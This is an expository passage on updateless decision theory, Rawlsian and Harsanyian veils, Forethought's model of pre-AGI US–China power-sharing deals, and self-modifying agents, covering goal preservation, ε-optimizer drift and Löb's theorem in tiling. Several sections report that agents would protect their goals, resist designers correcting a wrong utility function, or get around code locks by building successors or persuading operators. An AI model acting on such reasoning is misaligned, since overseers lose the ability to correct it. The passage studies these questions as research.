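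The weights can also differ. If Heads has a probability of 0.95, committing to pay has an expected value of −$45, so the agent should refuse. If it gave its Heads self and its Tails self equal weight, as Harsanyi does with people, it would still value the commitment at $450.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the members of a society all exist, so when a rule makes one of them poorer, someone else may actually be better off. Rawls objects to favoring one person's interests over another's in order to produce more good overall, because he thinks this treats the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi replies that a patient passed over for an antibiotic isn't being used for anything, and that giving absolute priority to a trivial need of the worst-off person would wrong everyone else more seriously. Neither argument applies easily to the coin game. An agent that pays after Heads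 isn't sacrificing one person to another, but it isn't helping anyone either, because the self that would have received $1,000 doesn't exist.

An agent might still care about that possible self to some extent. Suppose it cares c times as much about a dollar after Tails as about a dollar after Heads, and the two were equally likely. Then it should pay when c × $1,000 is more than $100. In Nesov's game, c therefore has to be more than a tenth. If the prize were $101, c would have to be more than about 0.99.

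### How much to hide

When an agent tries to choose as if from behind a veil of ignorance, its choice can depend on how much the veil hides. Suppose an agent once thought the predictor's coin was fair, later learned that it lands Heads 95 percent of the time, and has now seen it land Heads. The agent should refuse to pay if it sets aside only the result of the toss, but it should pay if it also sets aside what it learned about the coin's bias.

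Demski and colleagues' rule for demonstration tosses helps here. The agent should use what it learned about the coin only if the predictor does too. But the rule assumes that the agent has a sensible prior to go back to, and they doubt that a program with limited computing time has one. Before the program has had time to think, its beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy based on them is more or less arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want a bad prior to matter less once the agent has better information, but they don't yet know how to design such an agent.

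It is also hard to say what such a program should set aside, because it can change its mind by thinking longer, without observing anything new. Demski and colleagues therefore replace observations with the full list of the agent's beliefs, so that a policy assigns an act to every possible list. But a statement describing a whole list is much longer than any the agent has assigned a probability to so far, so it is hard for the agent to estimate how likely each list is.

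In Nesov's original game, the agent never knew about the game while ignorant of the toss, so it has to be told to act as it would have chosen to behind a veil it was never behind. Rawls asks the same of people, because he thinks that what they would have agreed to behind the veil, though they never actually agreed to it, shows which rules are fair. This matters to anyone who wants to treat others fairly. A selfish agent that has seen Heads has no such reason, because it doesn't owe fairness to a self that doesn't exist. Those who think it should act as it would have bound itself to act therefore need a different argument.

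### The world, one's position and one's values

Rawls's veil hides several kinds of fact, which affect a bargain differently. Someone may not know how the world will turn out, such as whether this will be a good year for wheat. They may not know their own position in it, like the farmers who know that hail will ruin one crop but not whose. They may also not know their own values, like Rawls's people, who don't know what they think makes a life good.

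An agent can handle uncertainty about the world or its position with a single utility function, because it wants the same things whatever it learns. If it doesn't know what it will want, V(π) may have no definite value. Suppose a program has an even chance of coming to care only about chess or only about music, and the chess lover and the music lover would do better under different policies. To add up their welfare, the program has to decide how many games of chess are worth one concert. It could decide by its present tastes, but both later selves may reject the answer. Comparing the welfare of different people raises the same problem, and Harsanyi acknowledges that his argument assumes such comparisons are possible, at least roughly.

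### When information destroys insurance

People who want to make a bargain behind a real veil have to do it before the veil lifts. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes how learning something early can hurt a group, even though any one member would benefit from learning it in secret.

In his main example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if the world is in state *a* and 80 if it is in state *b*. State *a* has a probability of 0.6, and people can trade claims to corn in each state. Someone who secretly learns that *a* will occur can sell his claims to corn in *b*, which he knows are worthless, and buy enough claims to corn in *a* to raise his total there from 200 units to about 333. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and nobody buys claims to corn in *b*. Everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, so the news doesn't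 benefit the group.

Early information is harmful when people start out with different risks and haven't yet traded. Suppose hail will hit one of two farmers, with equal odds. Each will have 100 units of grain if it misses him and 36 if it doesn't, and his utility is the square root of what he gets. Without a bargain, his expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, the same as from a certain 64 units. If they agree to share equally, each gets 68 units for certain. A reliable forecast of where the hail will fall would prevent the bargain, because the lucky farmer would no longer sign. Before knowing who will be hit, each farmer would therefore give up as much as 4 units to prevent the forecast.

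This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about one agent's free observation, because a public forecast changes what the other farmer will agree to. Hirshleifer also notes that the harm disappears if people can trade before the news comes out, and that news may help people produce more. In this example, if the farmer in the hail's path could use the forecast to save more than about 6 units of grain, ending up with more than about 42 instead of 36, both farmers would prefer the forecast to the bargain. They would do even better by signing the bargain first and then hearing the forecast.

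Later work states more exactly when information is harmful. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, shows that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand matches that of a single imaginary person who owns all the wealth. In the model in the working paper *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but limits their ability to trade risks with one another.

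How long people have to make a bargain depends on the kind of fact they don't know. Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge of things that time will reveal anyway, such as next year's weather, from discovery of things that stay hidden until someone looks, such as the millionth digit of pi. People have to make a bargain about the weather before it arrives, but they can wait to make one about a digit of pi until somebody is about to calculate it.

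### Sharing power before an intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies this reasoning to a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, often called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good agreements depend on shared uncertainty and will become impossible if everyone waits to learn more. Many people think instead that society should put off lasting commitments until it understands much more about the world after such a period.

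Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing 0. A side that wins with probability p has an expected utility of 4p, which is as good as having 10^(4p) units for certain.

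With even odds, the gamble is worth 100 certain units to each side. Agreeing to an even split would give each side 5,000, which is 50 times as much. As the odds become more uneven, the leader has less to gain from a deal. The last column shows how much of the 10,000 units is left after each side gets just enough to be indifferent between a deal and the gamble.

| Leader's chance of winning | Gamble's value to leader | Gamble's value to rival | Left to share |
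|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader, whose chance of winning is p, accepts an even split as long as 4p is no more than log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. So both sides accept an even split only when each side's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but it has to favour the leader. A leader with a 0.99 chance of winning wants at least 91 percent of the resources.

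With even odds, Harsanyi's rule supports the deal because it raises each side's expected utility, and Rawls's supports it because it raises the worst outcome from 1 unit to 5,000. But at odds of 0.99, the leader already has a good idea of who it will be, so its ignorance gives it little reason to be generous. Forethought accepts that the veil is only partial. It suggests that the more evenly the uncertainty is spread, the closer an agreement will come to maximising everyone's welfare, and that later agreements will depend more on bargaining power. Other countries aren't parties to the deal, and nothing in the model gives the two powers a reason to care about them.

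The width of the range depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. Someone who valued every unit equally would see almost no difference between 5,000 units for certain and an even chance of 10,000 or 1. If utility were the square root of resources, both sides would accept an even split only if each had between about a 0.30 and 0.70 chance of winning. A government that wanted total victory more than a secure share might not accept an even split at all.

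The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If one side secretly knows it is far ahead, it will turn down an even split. Offering an even split is therefore some evidence that a side doesn't expect to win easily, which may make the other side more reluctant to accept.

### The cost of waiting

Forethought argues that waiting should reduce the gains from a deal whatever the odds are now, though even the side that is behind might hope for better terms later. If both sides update correctly on the same evidence, they expect tomorrow's probability to equal today's on average. But a shift toward uneven odds reduces the gains by more than an equal shift toward even odds increases them.

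Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80 percent today and will be either 70 or 90 percent tomorrow, with equal probability. The amount left to share is 8,409 units today and will be either 9,353 or 6,016 tomorrow, an average of about 7,685.

If the two sides always split this amount equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by signing today. If it waits, it will get either 5,308 or 6,989. Because its utility is logarithmic, it values waiting as much as about 6,091 units for certain, so it would rather wait. The rival gets 4,211 by signing today, but values waiting at only about 3,759. The rival can therefore offer the leader better terms to sign now. For example, both would prefer a deal that gives the leader 6,150 and the rival 3,850 to waiting.

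In this example, a day's delay reduces the two sides' combined total by only about 150 units, because they will certainly sign tomorrow. The fall from 8,409 to 7,685 is in their gain from a deal compared with having no deal. Waiting loses them much more if it puts the deal itself in doubt, for example because the leader might win outright before anyone signs.

### Other things to trade on

The great-power deal depends on each side not knowing its own position. People can also gain from deals made while they are uncertain about the world. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy expands enormously and 10 if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has logarithmic utility and so cares more about avoiding the bad outcome. If they agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units in the good case and she will pay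 him 8 in the bad case, her expected holding rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's gamble was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5.

A third kind of deal depends on the answer to a moral question. Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit would do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether the theory is correct. He promises her all 50 of his units if it is, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Unlike people behind Rawls's veil, Ava and Ben know what they care about, but they are uncertain about a moral fact that would affect how much Ava can achieve.

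Ava and Ben also need someone to decide who has won, and moral questions are rarely settled to everyone's satisfaction. Forethought suggests they could agree on a future AI model to act as judge and on the exact question to ask it. It also expects an intelligence explosion to speed up research so much that long-standing questions may be settled within a few years, which would leave less time to make deals about them.

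### Enforcement and staged terms

A deal between great powers needs to be enforceable even once one of them expects to win. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't stop a country that can take nearly everything. Forethought considers having both sides grow at the same pace, so that each can punish small violations before the other gets too far ahead. It also considers AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the side that built them, and a jointly built force that neither side could capture. All of these require each side to be able to check what the other is doing, which may be difficult if the decisive technology can be developed in secret. Forethought is unsure whether any of them would work, though it is more hopeful than not.

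Courts could enforce agreements between individuals, but many would involve wealth that nobody owns yet. Under common law, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist. A bet on how governments will distribute the resources of space might therefore have no legal force.

The two powers could also start with a deal that covers only, say, the next 20 years, and negotiate again towards the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 included a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a short agreement may expire after the uncertainty is resolved. If the leader's chance of winning has risen to 0.99 by then, the rival can get at most 880 of the 10,000 units. And if both sides expect new talks, they may race to gain the stronger position before the talks begin.

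### Deciding before one is wise enough

The main worry about early deals is that people may make them before they understand what they are giving up. Regretting a fair bet after losing it doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. But people may also come to see that a deal was unwise given what they could have known at the time. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

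Forethought suggests several safeguards. Society could allow people to make a deal only if they can show that they understand it, although it would be hard to agree on a test. It could also limit how much anyone can promise away, for instance to 10 percent of their eventual share of future resources.

In the great-power model, such a limit would sacrifice surprisingly little. If each side promises the other 10 percent of whatever it ends up with, the winner keeps about 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each side values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so. The equivalent is 100 units for the gamble and 5,000 for an even split. The winner also has less reason to break its promise than under an even split, since doing so would raise its resources by only a ninth instead of doubling them.

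Deals could also include a clause that cancels them if they prove to have been badly conceived. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't usually enough. Forethought would allow broader grounds and suggests that the parties could agree on a future AI model to decide. But whoever loses will have good reason to claim that the deal was a mistake from the start. If the judge can't tell such a mistake from ordinary regret, the clause will undo the insurance whenever one side has to honour it. Even if it can, the parties have to trust it to judge the deal by what they could have known when they signed, although it knows how things turned out.

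## What should a self-modifying agent change, and what stops it from changing it back?

A bargain between people usually needs someone to enforce it. A program that can edit its own code might be able to enforce its own commitments, but the same ability would let it cancel them.

Before the toss in the coin game, such a program could change its later options, one rule in its policy, its whole decision rule, or its goals. Any of these changes can make it pay after Heads, but they differ in how many other situations they affect and how easily the program can reverse them.

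### Options, rules, decision theories and goals

The contract in *Counterfactual Mugging*, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it refuses to pay, changes only the agent's options. After Heads, the agent still wants money and still picks the act that leaves it richest. The contract covers only one game, so the agent needs a new one for each new game. The agent also has to rely on the third party to enforce the contract. The third party gets nothing if the agent pays the predictor, so both would be better off if the agent instead gave the third party $50 to tear up the contract and then refused to pay. A predictor that foresaw this would withhold the prize.

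The agent could instead add an instruction to its policy to pay if this predictor asks for $100 after Heads. This takes almost no effort, but the instruction is as narrow as the contract. A broader instruction, such as paying anyone who reports a lost coin toss, would also cover games in which paying is a bad policy because the coin nearly always lands Heads. It would also let anyone willing to lie about a toss collect $100.

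In a LessWrong discussion called *precommitting to paying omega*, a commenter describes a Cold War government that made a change of this kind. It needed to guarantee that it would retaliate after a nuclear attack, but realised that, as it stood, it wouldn't. So it gave officers who would retaliate a place in its chain of decision.

An agent that replaces its whole decision rule with updateless choice can work out whether to pay even in games it didn't foresee. But it is also committed in cases it never considered. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a predictor that would have explained how to build a safe AI if the coin had landed the other way, but now asks you to murder 15 people. Another replied that with stakes like these, you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met such a predictor. An updateless agent can act on that reply only if its prior gives enough weight to madness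 and fraud.

Agents that follow the standard theories may also never arrive at such a rule. A CDT agent's successor ignores forecasts based on older code, so Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying systems that start out close to CDT would not converge on a satisfactory decision procedure. They also conclude that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. LessWrong's article on updateless choice adds that self-modification is inherently risky.

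Finally, the agent can change what it wants. Suppose it comes to count each refusal of the predictor's request as a loss of $101. After Heads, it pays, because paying loses it only $100. This has the same effect as Nesov's contract, but with a smaller penalty and no third party.

The wording of the new goal matters a great deal because a goal can affect anything the agent does, whereas a contract matters only when its terms apply. If the agent instead counted each payment as a gain of $101, it would still pay after Heads, but by its own standard it would come out $1 ahead every time. It would then seek out people who ask for $100, even if they had never offered a prize.

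### Deleting the promise

An agent that has added only the instruction to pay still wants money, so after Heads it would delete the instruction to save $100. A predictor that can read the agent's code will foresee the deletion, so adding the instruction gains the agent nothing.

A second instruction that forbids deleting the first doesn't help, because the agent can delete both. An obstacle helps only if getting around it costs more than keeping the promise. If finding and removing the instruction took $150 of computing time, the agent would pay the predictor the promised $100, but it would break a promise to pay $200. The Cold War government has the same problem if it can dismiss its officers after the attack but before they act.

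The agent deletes its promise because some part of it still compares outcomes in the old way and can edit its code. To bind itself, the agent has to deal with that part, and one option is to remove that part's ability to edit. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, although the paper is about whether a machine can verify its own reasoning, not about promises.

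Such a lock also stops the agent from fixing a mistake in the locked part. And the agent may still get around it, for example by building a second machine without the instruction or persuading its operator to remove it. Demski and colleagues therefore want an AI system to have no *motive* to remove its safeguards, either directly or by manipulating people.

The agent could remove the motive by applying its new decision rule to edits as well as to payments. Before each edit, it would check whether the best policy by its prior includes that edit. After Heads, it would leave the instruction alone, because a policy of deleting it has an expected value $450 lower. Tiling theorems address whether an agent can be sure that its successors will keep reasoning this way. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to proving them.

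The other way to remove the motive is to change the goal. An agent that counts refusing as a loss of $101 has no reason to delete an instruction to pay. But it could still change its goal back, so we need to know whether it would want to.

### An action that picks the next policy

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where it fails.

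In the model, an agent acts and then observes something, over and over. Each action has two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}).

ǎ_t is the agent's action in the world at step t, and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that picks π_{t+1} = π_t leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, u_{t+1}, and its next action is the best one according to that function. Each step has a value between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor of γ < 1 per step, so the total value is at most 1/(1 − γ).

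The two versions are closely related, because any policy can be expressed as a utility function that gives 1 when the agent's latest action follows the policy and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that maximises this function will follow the policy. So an agent can turn an instruction to pay after Heads into a desire to have followed that instruction. It then has no motive to reverse the change.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent's attitude to such edits depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways of valuing it. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

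A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It types the command because it will then rate every later step at 1 and reach the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). After that, it no longer cares about chess and, in the worst case, cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. Such an agent would discard a goal of keeping promises just as readily.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. It therefore thinks that editing itself makes no difference, and has no reason to delete or protect a promise. It may ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

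A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will be the one choosing. It values an action at

E[ u_t + γ × V_t(π_{t+1}) ],

where V_t(π_{t+1}) is what it can expect from the next step onwards if π_{t+1} takes over, still measured by u_t. The realistic chess player ignores the bug, because a future self that was happy with any result would win fewer games.

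Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that do no harm by that standard, for instance to run faster. The proof covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might behave badly after a move the agent would never make. This matters only if a predictor bases its forecast on what the agent would do there.

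*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the conditions for this result. The agent must judge future scenarios by its current utility function and be able to predict how an edit will affect its later policy, and its goal must not itself favour modification.

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses an action and a successor policy together, and he shows that it will always choose its own policy as the successor. Another policy could do better only by choosing a better action and successor at some later step, which is impossible because the agent's own policy always chooses the best pair.

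Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that nothing in its environment can read or write its program. The first assumption is also Strotz's condition for a consumer to stick to his plans. Everitt and colleagues drop the second assumption and show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only harmless changes.

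### What happens when someone can read the code

Hibbard's third assumption rules out the coin game, because the predictor reads the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues also rule it out, by assuming that the agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and not on its edits to itself. Under that assumption, a promise to pay after Heads could never bring in the $1,000. It would cost $50 on average, so a realistic agent would not make it.

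The theorems imply that an agent that cares only about money will go on caring only about money. After Heads, it will therefore want to break its promise by deleting the instruction. So the theorems don't show that an agent will keep its promises.

But the theorems do help if the agent changes its goal. Suppose a realistic agent that cares only about money can edit itself before the predictor reads its code. If it keeps its goal, it can expect $0. If it edits itself to count refusals as a loss of $101, it will pay after Heads, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent can expect $450. Judged by its *present* goal, the change is worth making. Omohundro's argument fails here because the agent can expect more money if it stops caring only about money.

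Once the predictor has made its forecast, nobody reads the agent's code any more, so the assumptions of the theorems hold. After Heads, the agent considers restoring its old goal. It foresees that it would then refuse to pay. Under its new goal, refusing counts as a loss of $101 and paying as a loss of $100, so it keeps the new goal and pays. The same way of valuing the future leads it to change its goal before the forecast and keep the new one afterwards.

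An agent might also do this for reasons other than predictors. Haggstrom (2020), introducing a paper he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, says the theory of AI goals needs careful scrutiny when an AI has to deal with other agents. Suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips, and its programmers will switch it off unless it gives their welfare equal weight. If they can read its code, it may make more paperclips by actually changing its goal than by keeping it. An agent might also adopt a surrogate goal, which it takes on so that threats will target something it didn't originally care about.

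The new goal is just as stable if it turns out to be a mistake. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrong utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they want, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An agent that worded its own promise badly would defend the bad wording in the same way.

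### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that falls only slightly short of this can lose everything if it is able to edit itself.

An *ε-optimizer* is an agent whose expected total reward is at most ε below the best possible total. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the best possible total is 10, and ε is 0.01. At every step, the agent can choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. It chooses well for 66 steps, each time handing over to a slightly different policy. From step 67 on, its policies choose the worthless action forever. Discounted to step 1, the reward it misses is worth slightly less than 0.01, so the agent is within its permitted error, even though it falls short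 by the full 10 when measured from step 67.

An ε-optimizer's expected loss from step t onwards can be as high as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss. In this example, that limit rises tenfold about every 22 steps. The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the faster the limit rises.

Other imperfections don't build up like this. If an agent has a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs but always finds the best action by its own standards, it has no reason to make edits that look harmful by those standards. Its errors cause some loss, but the limit on that loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The last column gives the limits for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

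| Source of error | Most the agent can lose from step t on | Example, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

Here ε stands for a different kind of error in each row. For the utility function, it is the largest error in the value of any one step, and for beliefs it is the largest error in the probability of any set of next observations.

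Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that discounts the future too heavily. Its loss has a fixed limit too, but the limit can be very high. If the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the right one is 0.99, the limit under their formula is about 87 out of a possible 100. Such an agent would choose full value for about six steps and nothing afterwards over waiting six steps and getting full value from then on. It would do this whether or not it could edit itself.

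These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. Their agent can make any edit at any time, nobody corrects it, and it runs forever. Like Everitt and colleagues, they also assume that nothing outside the agent responds to its edits. Their comparison with an agent that can't edit itself assumes that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice in every situation. Without that assumption, a fixed policy could also behave well for 66 steps and then badly forever, and do just as much damage.

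How much the later loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later steps really matter less, the agent in the example has lost less than 0.01, which is negligible. But designers may care about the distant future as much as the present, and use a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computing. In that case, the loss at step 67 should be counted in full, without discounting.

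### Which commitments are exposed

Promises that fall due late are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Suppose the hitchhiker changes its goal so that it would lose a full unit of utility, the most any one step can be worth, if it failed to pay the driver. The driver takes it to the city, but payment isn't due until step 45. With γ at 0.9, a loss of one unit at that step counts for less than 0.01 at step 1, so an ε-optimizer with ε = 0.01 could switch to a policy that won't pay and still be within its permitted error. A driver who could read the code closely enough would see this and leave the hitchhiker in the desert.

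Promises about unlikely events have a similar weakness. Tětek and colleagues' limit applies to the agent's average loss over everything it might observe, so the loss after a particular observation can be much larger. An agent that gives some event a probability of 1 in 1,000 could lose all 10 units after it and still lose only 0.01 on average. Similarly, a government that expects never to suffer a nuclear attack could let its retaliation plans decay and, by its own estimate, lose almost nothing on average, unless its enemies can see what it has done.

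Adding an instruction is the weakest kind of binding for an agent that can edit itself freely, because the agent's unchanged goal gives it a reason to remove the instruction. A contract binds the agent only as long as the other party is unwilling to cancel it. The theorems support a change of goal, but only if the agent judges its edits by its current goal, foresees their effects and makes almost no errors in choosing between them. Even then, the change is worth making only if somebody can read the code, and the theorems guarantee that it lasts only if nobody reacts to further edits. A change of decision rule can also last if the new rule governs edits too, but neither Hibbard nor Everitt and colleagues prove this, because their agents update on observations in the ordinary way.

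## Can an agent trust the successor it writes to keep the commitment?

If an agent rewrites itself before the coin toss, its successor, or perhaps its successor's successor, will face the predictor's request after Heads. The rewrite earns the $1,000 only if every program in this chain keeps the commitment, so the agent needs a reason to think they will.

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it could modify the other and doesn't prefer to. The two may be earlier and later stages of one agent, or separate agents such as a person and an AI system. A design *tiles* if its earlier stages trust its later ones, so that the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

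### Approving acts one cannot foresee

For a single coin game, an agent can run its successor on the input "Heads" and see whether it pays. But an agent usually writes a successor to get better decisions than it can make itself, and it can't predict all of those decisions in advance. Someone who could predict a chess program's every move would play as well as the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed the *Vingean principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's acts. The agent must instead reason from the successor's general properties, for instance that it acts only after checking the act in a certain way. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that a writer can't work out exactly what a much smarter character would do.

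The agent could also test the successor on sample problems. Programmers already do this with coding agents that edit their own code, keeping the versions that score best on software tasks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Their finding is about skill, but a commitment also has to survive in descendants that nobody has tested.

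### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that relies on proof. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, so write □φ for "T proves φ". You might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, since this only means that φ is true if T proves it. But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955,

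if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable in T, then φ) only if it can already prove φ. The argument uses a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent. It proves □ψ too, because it can check its own proofs. Together these give φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
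2. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1 gives □ψ → φ.
3. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ.
4. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why the agent can't approve its own kind

Suppose an agent performs an act only if it can prove in T that its commitment will hold if it performs that act. It wants to write a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. For each act b, let S_b be the statement "if the successor performs b, the commitment holds."

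1. The successor will perform b only if it finds a proof of S_b. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove "if the successor performs b, then □S_b."
2. Writing the successor is itself an act. Before performing it, the agent has to prove that the commitment will hold whatever the successor does, which means proving S_b for every b.
3. It could get S_b from step 1 if it could prove □S_b → S_b, or in other words that the successor's proof would be reliable.
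4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove □S_b → S_b only if it can already prove S_b without relying on the successor.

The agent would therefore have to check every act the successor might perform, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent itself acts on proofs in T, but it can't approve a successor on the grounds that the successor will do the same.

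### Ways round the obstacle

The agent could give its successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can prove that T₉ is reliable, so it can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten handovers the agent is down to T and can't approve another successor as strong as itself. An agent that rewrites itself every day would need to start with T₃₆₅ to last a year. The agent can prove a little less after each rewrite, and no finite starting level is high enough for a commitment with no end date.

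Certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment has some convenient basic properties. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what) with a particular structure have these properties. An agent in another environment would first have to prove that the properties hold there.

The agent could also try to prove only that safety proofs will exist, and not that its successor is safe. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) revived this old suggestion, which avoids the difficulty in step 3. The agent already knows that the successor will perform b only if a proof of S_b exists, and it no longer has to show that such a proof would be reliable. Payor uses the idea to get tiling in a small example, but expects the method to be brittle. Someone who trusts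 T can conclude from the existence of a safety proof that the successor is safe, but the agent can't draw that conclusion within T, so it still hasn't proved what it wants.

A simpler solution is for the agent never to rewrite the part of itself that approves changes. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, an appeal for help with tiling research, doubted that the Löbian obstacle has to be solved for every purpose. He accepted that it matters for a system that rewrites itself without limit until it reaches superintelligence, but he was more interested in designs where the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed and everything below it can become very powerful. The agent then can't repair a mistake in the fixed part, which is a drawback of any lock on its code.

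### Probability instead of proof

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may therefore avoid the obstacle if it approves a successor because it expects good results, without proving they will follow. Armstrong didn't show that such an agent would tile. Demski and colleagues prove several tiling theorems for updateless agents, but describe the results as preliminary sketches.

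One model separates what a policy does from how it does it. Some acts in the model are self-modifying: they fix what the agent will do after certain other observations. Each self-modifying act *a* has a counterpart *â* that looks the same to outsiders but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to.

To find the *effective policy* of a policy π, take a self-modifying act a that π prescribes after observation o and make these changes:

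- After o, prescribe â instead of a.
- After any observation whose response a would have altered, prescribe the altered response.
- Leave everything else as it was.

Repeating this step until no self-modifying acts are left gives the effective policy, eff(π). For example, an agent's policy might be to install an instruction to pay as soon as it hears of the coin game, and to refuse after Heads if it has no such instruction. Its effective policy is then to pretend to install the instruction and pay after Heads.

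The procedure must end in a single answer, so Demski and colleagues exclude edits that keep undoing one another and edits whose result depends on the order of removal. They also assume that every edit is certain to work.

Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility.

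**Theorem 1.** *Given policy fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.*

For the proof, take any self-modifying policy π_m. Its effective policy contains no self-modifying acts, so removing such acts from it again changes nothing:

eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m).

The two policies π_m and eff(π_m) therefore have the same effective behaviour. By policy fairness,

E(u | π_m) = E(u | eff(π_m)),

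where E(u | π) is the agent's expected utility, by its prior, if it has policy π. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good one that modifies nothing.

In the coin game, installing the instruction and simply paying after Heads are both worth $450, so the agent gains nothing by adding the instruction. The theorem does allow edits that leave expected utility unchanged, as does the result Everitt and colleagues proved for realistic agents. But their model excludes anyone who responds to the agent's edits, while the theorem's model allows a predictor that responds only to effective behaviour.

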